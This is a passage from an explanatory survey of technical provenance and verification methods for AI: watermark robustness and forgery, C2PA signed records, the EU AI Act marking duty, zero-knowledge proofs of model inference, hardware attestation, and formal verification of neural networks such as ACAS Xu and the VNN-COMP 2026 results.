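SynthID-Text, as Google configured it, has a weaker property. The watermark doesn't change the probability of any single response, but it makes responses to the same prompt somewhat less varied, because the same four tokens always lead to the same numbers. Christ and colleagues avoid this repetition by leaving the opening of each response unmarked until it is unpredictable enough that it will almost certainly never recur, then using that opening as the seed for the rest. A short or predictable answer therefore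 carries no watermark.

### Editing and forgery

An undetectable watermark can still be removable. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without seriously damaging the text or image. They prove that, under assumptions they consider natural, no strong watermark can exist. Roughly, most requests have many good answers, and a watermark that rarely flags human writing must leave most of those answers unmarked. The researchers also removed the watermarks of three published text schemes with only minor loss of quality. They expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

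The theorem concerns a determined editor, and many people who pass off a chatbot's text as their own are less determined. Anthropic says light editing probably won't remove its mark completely, but replacing every word will.

Forgery is the opposite problem, where someone makes a detector attribute text to a model that did not write it. Protection against forgery conflicts with resistance to editing. If a watermark survives the insertion of any one word, it survives the insertion of "not", and the detector then attributes to the model a statement it never made. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) is one attempt to provide both.

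Even without an attacker, a watermark can show only that a model was probably involved. Axios warned that a press release written by people could pick up an AI mark when Claude cleans it up. The likelihood depends on how much Claude changes. In the green-list example, if the model replaces 10 of the 200 words, all with green ones, the expected number of green words rises from 50 to about 57, and the score is only 1.2. But in a translation the model chooses every word, and Anthropic confirms that Claude's translations carry the mark.

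### Signed records

C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, uses signed records. A program that makes or edits a file attaches a record stating, for example, which tool produced the file and whether it used AI. The program computes hashes of the content and the statements, which are short strings that change if anything in either changes, and signs the hashes with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate from a recognised authority shows which company the key belongs to.

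The records can form a chain. A camera signs a photograph when taking it. When a picture editor crops the photograph, the editing software writes and signs a second record that lists the change and includes the first. A reader's software can then trace the signatures back to the camera. If somebody later alters the picture but leaves the record in place, the hashes no longer match and the check fails.

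A valid signature guarantees that neither the content nor the statements have changed since the key holder signed them, provided that nobody has stolen the key or broken the signature scheme. The statements may still be false or misleading. For example, a camera will sign a photograph of a screen that shows a fake.

The record is also easy to lose, because it is stored in metadata that many platforms discard when they compress uploaded pictures. Taking a screenshot also removes it. A missing record does not raise suspicion, because billions of files never had one. OpenAI therefore uses both signed records and watermarks for its images. According to the explanation quoted by InfoQ (2026), C2PA carries the detailed context, and SynthID preserves a signal when the metadata is lost.

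Tests on social media in 2025 suggest that viewers seldom saw any of this information. That October, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. Indicator, a publication about online deception, made 516 posts of AI-generated content on five platforms and found that about 30 percent received a label. When a label is missing, the platform may have deleted the record, or it may have been able to read the record but chosen not to show anything. Better cryptography would not fix either problem. Both tests took place before marking became compulsory in the EU.

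### The EU marking duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. Providers of generative AI systems must mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that they are AI-generated. The marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Organisations that use such systems must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

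Systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply with the marking duty. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Machine-readable marking is therefore at the highest level of use, required by a rule, although the law does not require a particular technique.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, is more specific. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can rely on its measures to show that they comply with the law. Other companies have to convince national authorities that their own methods are adequate. According to the press standards body IPTC, the code calls for both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. IPTC notes that only C2PA fits the code's description of the metadata,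 although the code does not name it. Signatories must also provide free detection tools, and their AI systems must keep existing marks on material that users feed into them, as far as is technically feasible. By February 2, 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together, so that a fact-checker does not have to try each company's tool in turn. IPTC adds that no existing technique meets all four of the law's criteria.

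Some critics argued that compulsory watermarks would make AI writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words (reported in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The Gemini experiment supports her claim about quality. The threshold also makes sense for detection, since shorter texts rarely contain enough evidence of a watermark.

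The law has increased adoption. Kirchenbauer and colleagues published their scheme in January 2023, and Google had a working product the next year, but other large developers held back. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI scrapped its plans for a text watermark after almost 30 percent of surveyed ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had one. A drop in use matters less when competitors have the same legal duty. OpenAI has now signed the code's section for providers, as have Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. A European Commission (2026) list shows 95 signatories for that section and 192 for the section on disclosure. Anthropic says it watermarks Claude because of the law. It does so worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region.

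There is no comparable evidence about deception. The numbers of signatories and marked images measure use, as do the 50 million checks that Google reported for the SynthID verifier in its Gemini app. Uuk's newsletter also cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know that AI made it. But people may scroll past a labelled picture and still believe what it shows. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to compare how often people believe false content with and without labels, and check whether unlabelled fakes become more convincing once people expect labels. Some deceivers will avoid the marks because, as Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge, watermarking is difficult to enforce on open-source models that anyone can run.

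## Zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware

A customer who pays for a particular model cannot tell from the answers whether the provider ran that model or a cheaper one. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in mid-2024. At 11 of 31 access points, the distribution of answers differed from the one produced by the weights (the model's parameters) that Meta had released. Some of the differences may have had innocent causes, but customers had no way to know.

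An auditor wants to know that the model in use is the one the auditor tested. A government that agrees to limit AI development wants to know what a foreign data centre has trained, and on what data. Either could check by repeating the computation if it had the weights and data, but weights are trade secrets and the data may be private.

### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true by answering the verifier's random questions. The proof is complete if an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement. It is sound if no prover can convince the verifier of a false one, except with a tiny probability. In practical systems, soundness usually holds only against provers with limited computing power.

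Most proofs for large models use the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check a claimed sum without adding up all its terms. Suppose the prover claims that h(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy adds up to 11 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The prover first sums over y alone and sends the result, q₁(x) = 5x + 3. The verifier checks that q₁(0) + q₁(1) = 11, picks a random number, say 4, and computes q₁(4) = 23. The prover must now show that h(4, 0) + h(4, 1) = 23, and sends q₂(y) = 7y + 8. The verifier checks that q₂(0) + q₂(1) = 23, picks another random number, say 10, and confirms that q₂(10) and h(4, 10) are both 78.

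A prover who claimed 12 would have to send a false function in the first round, such as 6x + 3. This equals the correct function, 5x + 3, only at x = 0, so unless the verifier happens to pick 0, the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. In real systems, the verifier picks from so many numbers that the prover's chance of avoiding this is negligible. A sum of a million terms takes only about 20 rounds. Every entry in a matrix product is a sum of this kind, and neural networks spend most of their computation on matrix products.

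A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the statement is true. Cryptographers define this precisely by requiring a simulator, an efficient program that does not know the secret but can produce conversations the verifier cannot distinguish from real ones. A real conversation therefore gives the verifier nothing it could not have got from the simulator. The prover can also create a proof without the verifier present by deriving the verifier's questions from a hash of everything sent so far, and anyone can check the finished proof later.

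### Proving one answer

Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, describe the usual way to prove that a model produced an answer. It has four steps.

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that ties the provider to them without revealing them. An auditor can record the fingerprint of the model they tested.
2. Provider and verifier agree on an arithmetic circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications that leads from the prompt and the weights to the answer. All the numbers are integers modulo a prime.
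3. The provider runs the model, keeps the intermediate values, and works backwards from the answer. Sumcheck turns a claim about one layer's outputs into a claim about the outputs of the layer before it, until only claims about the prompt and the weights remain.
4. The verifier checks each round. The provider then opens the commitment at a random point to show that the last claim fits the published fingerprint.

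The proof guarantees that the answer equals F(W, x), where W is the committed weights, x is the prompt and F is the computation the circuit describes.

### Why the proofs are expensive

The circuit can only add and multiply, but a network also needs other functions, such as softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. Building an exponential out of additions and multiplications takes a lot of computation, so the prover puts all permitted pairs of inputs and outputs in a table and proves that every pair the model used appears there. In one experiment in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof for 4,096 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters took 139 billion of these table lookups. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), softmax accounted for 56 to 64 percent of the proving time for four models of just over a billion parameters.

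Floating-point numbers, which AI chips normally use, cause a different problem because the chip rounds after each operation. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 when added from left to right, but 101 when the two small numbers are added first. Chips change the order of additions for speed, so the same prompt can produce different answers, but a proof needs a single correct result. Most provers therefore replace the model with a version that uses only integers.

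This replacement can make the model less accurate. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open Chinese model, predicted the same next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions in a test text. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 81.8 percent, compared with 83.2 percent for the original. The provider has to serve the integer version to customers, because the proof does not cover the original.

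The prover also has to handle far more data than the model contains. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The computation fits on an 80-gigabyte processor only because the program processes one layer at a time.

### Proving times

The table compares published figures from Sanjaya and colleagues, Solberg, and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). The hardware ranges from a single processor core to a data-centre graphics processor, so only large differences are meaningful.

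| System | Model and parameters | Tokens | Proving time | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion | 2,048 | 803 s | 0.39 |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million | 64 | 147.7 s | 2.3 |
| zkPyTorch (2025) | Llama 3, 8 billion | 1 | 150 s | 150 |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 0.023 |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion, of which each token uses about 16 billion | 24 prompts of 1,024 | 223 s | 0.009 |

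The gap between the time needed to prove a model's output and the time needed to run the model has narrowed greatly. The zkGPT proof took about 1,560 times as long as running GPT-2 on the same machine. Solberg's proofs for Qwen2.5 took 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model, and cost 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Anthropic's FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server needs to process the prompt, according to Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026). Attestable, a start-up, reported proofs at 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labels its results as alpha.

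Sable and FlashProve each lack something a commercial chatbot needs. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choice of words, but it is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks a single token, the most likely continuation of the prompt. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard.

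Checking only a random sample of the computation also saves work. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, k random checks miss all of it with probability (1 − σ)^k. For σ = 0.5 and k = 105, that is about 1 in 10³¹. Song's design checks the model's own floating-point arithmetic this way, within a margin for rounding, so the provider does not need an integer version. But at the default setting, a provider could cheat on just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to a tenth of the computation takes 691 checks instead of 105.

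Proofs of training are much further from practical use. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, a three-month training run would take 250 years to prove on the same hardware. Narrower claims take less computation to prove. *zkLLMPoT* proves only that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chose, and the computation required does not depend on how long training took. Another system proves that each step of differentially private training clipped the gradients and added the declared noise, but the largest model it has handled has 11.2 million parameters.

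As of September 2026, none of the four vendors examined in *Beyond Training* (2026) offered zero-knowledge proofs of inference. Anthropic open-sourced FlashProve in November, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that it was presented as "intermediate progress". Outsiders can run both FlashProve and Sable, so the method is close to being a maintained research tool, but it is too early to tell whether anyone will maintain the software.

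### Computing on hidden data

Two related methods hide the customer's data from whoever runs the model. One is homomorphic encryption, which lets the server compute on encrypted numbers. For example, the server can add two encrypted numbers to get an encrypted sum, which only the customer can decrypt. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran all 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter model this way on a 128-token input, using one graphics processor.

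In secure multi-party computation, several parties each hold a random-looking share of the data. To split the number 7, the customer can give one server 52 and the other −45. Each server can add its shares of two numbers without learning either number, but to multiply them, the servers must exchange messages. Running a model takes billions of multiplications. Zhou and colleagues cite a system that took about five minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. *EncFormer* (2026) combines both methods and is still about 30,000 times slower than ordinary inference on small models such as GPT-2.

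Most of these systems also assume that the servers follow the protocol and merely try to learn what they can. Such systems therefore protect a patient's records from a curious provider, but do not show that the provider ran the right model.

### Attestation

Trusted hardware requires much less computation than zero-knowledge proofs. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a processor and certifies the matching public key. When a program starts in a protected part of the processor, the chip computes a hash of the program. On request, in a step called attestation, the chip signs this hash together with a random number from the customer, so that the provider cannot reuse an old reply. The customer's device checks the signature, compares the hash with that of a program the customer trusts, and sends encrypted data only if both checks pass. If the hash also covers the weights, attestation can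 show which model was loaded.

Zhou and colleagues report that the protected mode on Nvidia's Hopper processors slows most language-model queries by less than 7 percent. Deployed products already use attestation, including Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Its servers also keep no data after a request, and Apple publishes their software images for inspection. Google's Private AI Compute, introduced in 2025, takes a similar approach for requests from its phones to Gemini models. Google's new training system for its keyboard models also relies on secure server hardware.

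Unlike a cryptographic proof, attestation requires trust in the manufacturer's design, firmware and handling of keys. Anyone who extracts a chip's key can sign false statements that look valid. An attacker with access to the machine can try to tap the connection between the processor and memory, interfere with the power supply, or work out secrets from the chip's power use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting on verifying AI development, warns that such hardware typically offers limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. It adds that current versions are usually impractical for the largest frontier models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

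How much this matters depends on who the attacker is. A phone user mainly needs protection from a curious employee or a hacker who breaks in over the internet. A government checking compliance with a treaty has to worry about the country that owns the data centre, because that country can take the chips apart. The workshop summary therefore suggests adding tamper-detecting enclosures and sensors that measure power use from outside.

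Customers cannot use attestation or proofs without the provider's cooperation. Zhou and colleagues describe a statistical alternative that compares a service's answers with those from the published weights. With about ten samples per prompt, it detected a range of changes with a median success rate of 77.4 percent. For closed models, it can only show that a service has changed since an earlier test.

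### Signed model files

The simplest method borrowed from cryptography is a digital signature on a model file. As with a C2PA record, anyone who downloads the file can check that it has not changed. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a standard tool for this in 2025, developed with Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. Nvidia signs the models it publishes in its catalogue.

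Zhou and colleagues cite a scan that found 91 malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models. These models run code when someone loads them. A signature stops an attacker from passing off an altered file as Nvidia's, but a malicious publisher can sign a malicious model. Signatures also do not help customers of a hosted chatbot, who never receive the file.

### Audits and treaties

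Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) argues that proofs of inference could help to verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. The workshop summary makes a similar case. Competing companies and countries may be willing to slow down only if they can show one another that they have done so, but none of them wants to reveal its weights. Proofs could also let customers check that their answers come from a model that has been audited, if the auditor publishes a fingerprint of the weights it tested. Companies have their own reason to want such proofs, which would expose an employee or intruder who had tampered with a model.

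The main reply is that a proof shows which computation ran, not whether it was safe. A proof that a model gave an answer is just as valid if the answer helps someone build a weapon. The safety evidence has to come from the audit, and the proof only shows that the provider is running the model that was audited. That is still useful, because a test result means little if the provider can quietly change the model afterwards.

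A more serious gap for treaties is that a proof covers only the computations somebody chooses to prove. A country could provide perfect proofs for one data centre while training a forbidden model in another. Even within a declared site, inspectors would need evidence that the chips had no time or memory left for other work. At the workshop, Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND outlined one approach, in which a data centre would have to answer challenges about the contents of its memory or prove that it had erased those contents. Inspectors would still need other ways to find undeclared sites, such as tracking chip sales and electricity use.

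## Neural network verification

Neural network verification uses formal verification to check how a model would behave on inputs that a proof of inference does not cover. A program tries either to prove that a trained network has a stated property for every input in some set, or to find an input in that set that violates the property.

### From a property to a proof

The specification consists of a set X of inputs and a set S of acceptable outputs. For a network f, the property is

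f(x) ∈ S for every x ∈ X.

In the panda example, X contains every image whose pixel values all lie within ε of the original's, and S contains every output that ranks "panda" first. If the program finds an image in X whose output is not in S, anyone can confirm the violation by running the network on that image. Proving that no violation exists is harder, because X contains too many images to try one by one.

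Many networks are built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Suppose a network computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and y must never exceed 1.5. The property holds because y is the absolute value of x, which is at most 1. The simplest verification method, interval arithmetic, cannot prove it. This method tracks the smallest and largest value each quantity could take. Each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the method can only show that y is between 0 and 2. It does not account for both ReLUs depending on the same x, which prevents them from both reaching 1 at once.

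Bounds that are too wide can leave a true property unproven but can never prove a false one, so the method is sound. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that such methods make "stupid mistakes" through over-approximation but work well in practice.

One remedy is to split the problem on the sign of x. If x is between 0 and 1, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0, so y is between 0 and 1. The other case is symmetric. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1.

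Another remedy is to bound each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. If the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

In the example, the upper lines are (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2. When the program adds them, x cancels out and leaves y ≤ 1, without any splitting. The lower bound depends on the choice of slopes. Slopes of 1 and 0 give only y ≥ x, where x can be as low as −1, while two equal slopes give the correct y ≥ 0.

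The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, bounds each unit's output with straight lines, carries these bounds through every layer, and adjusts the lines' slopes, α, to tighten the result. The bounds often remain too loose in deep networks, so it adds a search called branch and bound. It splits one unit into its "on" and "off" cases, computes new bounds for each, drops any case in which the property is now proven, and splits the others again. The β in the name stands for multipliers that incorporate the on-or-off conditions into the bounds. Graphics processors can work on many cases at once.

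A network with 300 ReLU units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off. The general verification problem is NP-complete, so every known algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case. Practical verifiers depend on handling most units without considering the on and off cases separately.

### A collision-avoidance table in 45 networks

The field's best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft to choose one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers computed the best advice in advance and stored it in a table. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) describe a version of the table with five scores for each of 120 million situations. It took up more than 2 gigabytes,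 too much for certified aircraft computers. They estimated that anything below 120 megabytes would fit on older hardware.

Neural networks trained to imitate the table needed only 2.4 megabytes. The final design used 45 of them, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. Julian and colleagues found that a network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency in millions of simulated encounters.

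Simulations cannot rule out a bad advisory between the tested points, so Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to prove properties of the networks. Their program extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent, repairs these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only after repeated repairs. Splitting about 10 percent of the units was often enough to settle the rest. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

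Reluplex proved that none of the 42 networks tested ever advises "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an intruder directly ahead. Checking another property, about distant and slow intruders, took about 110 hours of computing. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks tested and ran out of time on the other four.

Some properties were false. In one case a network contradicted the table, and the researchers planned to retrain it. In another, 35 networks broke a rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the intruder is far away. This rule was too strict, and the researchers later accepted the behaviour because the networks are designed to favour repeating their previous advisory.

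Reluplex also used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors could in principle make a proof wrong. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, avoid the problem by rounding the inputs to a grid before they reach the network. In their experiment, they then ran the network on all 860,672 grid points in less than a second. This works only for networks with a handful of inputs. They had to train their own networks because the original developers could not release the training data for regulatory reasons.

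### Why proven properties did not prevent collisions

Reluplex checked one advisory at a time. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied the closed loop, in which the system issues a new advisory every second and the aircraft follows it. They made the system's task easier by assuming perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

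They worked backwards from near collisions, defined as two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. They divided these states into about 1.27 million small sets. For each set, their program calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and which of those positions would have produced the required advisory. It repeated this step until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range. To keep the number of cases finite, the program rounded positions, speeds and headings before running the networks.

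The search usually found a path to a near collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounters on the original networks without rounding, and the near collisions still happened. In one, a slow aircraft received a turn command as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but could not get out of the way in time. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

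Both sets of results are correct. Reluplex proved that the next advisory is of the right kind in certain situations. The properties it proved leave out the aircraft's speed and turning rate, which affect whether the turn comes early enough. They also don't constrain the advisory ten seconds later, which may undo the first one. A proof of collision avoidance has to cover the whole sequence.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded version of the system safe in 32 minutes when they restricted the aircraft using it to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They also compared their method with random simulation, using batches of 1.5 million encounters. In level flight, a batch contained about 17 near collisions. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, the average fell to 0.07, so most batches would have contained no near collisions.

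Bak and Tran did not run the lookup table through the same encounters, so nobody can tell from their results how many of the near collisions the compression caused.

There is no published account of these 45 networks flying. ACAS Xu itself flew on NASA's Ikhana aircraft in a successful 2014 test, but Julian and colleagues report only simulations for the networks. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system relies on certified tables in operation and that the networks remain a proposal. The closest published case is the flight test by Cofer and colleagues mentioned earlier, in which a monitor could take over from a collision-avoidance network.

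Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the networks with the tables and found that they matched 92 to 99 percent of the "clear of conflict" entries, but only 57 to 70 percent of the entries that call for a turn. Julian and colleagues had reported 90 to 94 percent for turns. Boniol's tables use ten values for the time to loss of vertical separation and the networks use nine, so part of the gap may come from different versions of the table. Boniol and colleagues propose compressing the table with a decision diagram that merges repeated patterns and reproduces every advisory exactly. If the diagram is small enough for aircraft computers, the original reason for using neural networks would no longer apply.

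### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The 2025 edition ranked 7 tools on 16 regular benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A year later there were 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks, with 3,373 problems in all. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give these results for the regular track:

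| Place | Tool | Problems solved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 2,048 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 1,677 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
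| 12 | SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 254 | 955 |

The ranking gives every benchmark equal weight, so a tool can solve more problems than another and still place lower. A tool loses 15 times as many points for a wrong answer as it earns for a correct one.

The winner solved 94 percent of the problems, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. That percentage is a poor guide to how verifiers would do on a randomly chosen network, because almost a third of the problems concern a single network, a classifier of sentences with about 4,000 parameters, and because several benchmarks leave out problems that a basic method can already solve.

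The largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters, but it accounts for only 18 problems, some of which allow only a single pixel to change. The two vision transformers, which use the same type of architecture as language models, have fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Some image-generating networks with transformer parts are much larger, with up to 68 million parameters, but only five of their inputs vary. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to a problem's difficulty, which also depends on how many inputs can change, by how much, and how many units those changes can switch on or off.

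Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard programs have to keep all the weights and bounds on one graphics processor. They adapt techniques from the training of large models to spread the work over several processors.

Two developers, including Stanley Bak of the ACAS Xu study, built the second-placed tool, vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. Vibecheck finished 56 problems behind the winner and gave no wrong answers, which suggests that an expert can now produce a competitive verifier quickly.

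The wrong answers matter because a verifier's only advantage over testing is that people can rely on its proofs. Agate's developer blames its wrong answers on a last-minute bug that garbled its counterexamples. SobolBox is unsound by design, since it reports that a property holds when its search finds no violations, even though the search may have missed some. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but most verifiers provide no similar way to check a proof. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

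### Certified training

Verifiers do poorly on networks trained in the usual way, because the bounds they compute widen from layer to layer. Certified training makes a network easier to verify. At each step, it computes bounds on the outputs for all permitted changes to an image, then adjusts the parameters to improve the worst outcome those bounds allow. Current methods combine this with adversarial training, which trains on attacks found by search and provides no proof on its own.

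Certified accuracy, the usual measure, is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label. Ladner and colleagues describe a new benchmark built on recent networks of this kind. It uses small photographs from CIFAR-10, which has 10 categories, and TinyImageNet, which has 200. The α,β-CROWN verifier could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 images per network.

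| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

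Ordinary classifiers exceed 95 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Protecting against changes of 8/255, about 3 percent of the brightness range, lowers accuracy on unaltered images by almost 40 percentage points. The undecided images also make networks hard to compare. The wide network in the second row has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but its true robustness could be anywhere from 60.3 to 74.6 percent.

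### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no analysis of the network's layers. A program adds random noise to an image many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the normally distributed noise on each pixel value, and let p be the probability of the winning label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if p is above one half, the label stays the same for every change to the image of length less than

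R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The theorem holds because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the old cloud overlaps the new one, which limits how far p can fall. Even for the worst possible classifier, which has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, p stays above one half until the shift reaches R.

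With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius R is about 0.58. An attacker who changes a single pixel value would have to move it by more than half its range to change the prediction. But if the attacker spreads the change evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, the guarantee covers only changes of up to 0.0015 per value, less than half the smallest step in an 8-bit file.

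The program has to estimate p by sampling, often with 100,000 runs per image, so each guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, typically set at 0.1 percent. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which must run the network many times for every decision. But the method works on large networks. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues used an image-generating model to clean the noisy copies before classifying them, and reported 71 percent certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a standard set of full-size photographs in 1,000 categories.

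### Small changes and real failures

Both kinds of guarantee apply to small changes to a single image. The label may be wrong even if those changes do not alter it, and the proof does not cover larger, visible changes.

Researchers have tried to specify more realistic changes. One competition benchmark tests whether a classifier gives the same label when a robot's camera moves or turns. The movements are about a hundredth of a millimetre and the turns a few ten-thousandths of a degree, far smaller than any a working robot would make.

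The best argument for these proofs is that a sound one covers every attack within ε, including those nobody has invented yet. A defence without such a proof may survive every known attack and still fail against the next one. The proofs' value depends on whether real attackers have a reason to stay within ε. They do if they need a change that people cannot see, as when someone alters a picture to get it past an automatic filter without a human reviewer noticing, but someone who puts a sticker on a road sign has no such constraint.

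Verification fits better where a network has a few inputs with a clear physical meaning. In some benchmarks of this kind, the task is to check whether a network that plans power flows keeps a grid within its limits, or whether one that looks up database records stays within a maximum error. In others, it is to check learned Lyapunov and barrier functions, which help to prove that a controller is safe. Even here, no benefit has been measured yet. Published results give the number of properties proven, and nobody has compared accidents or successful attacks with and without verification.

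### Use in aviation and engineering

The aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace contributed a competition benchmark with three networks that estimate how long a mechanical part will last from in-flight sensor readings. The networks have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters. One property requires the estimate to stay stable when some readings change by 5 to 40 percent. Another requires the estimate to move in the right direction as a reading changes. Engineers can explain both properties to a regulator more easily than a limit on pixel changes.

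Collins worked on the same kind of network with EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. Their joint study, *ForMuLA* (2023), examined how formal methods could support the approval of learned components in aircraft. It was a research project and did not lead directly to an approved product. MathWorks, which makes the engineering software MATLAB, sells tools that engineers can combine with its verification library to compute output bounds and check robustness. The company also helped pay for the computing in the 2026 competition.

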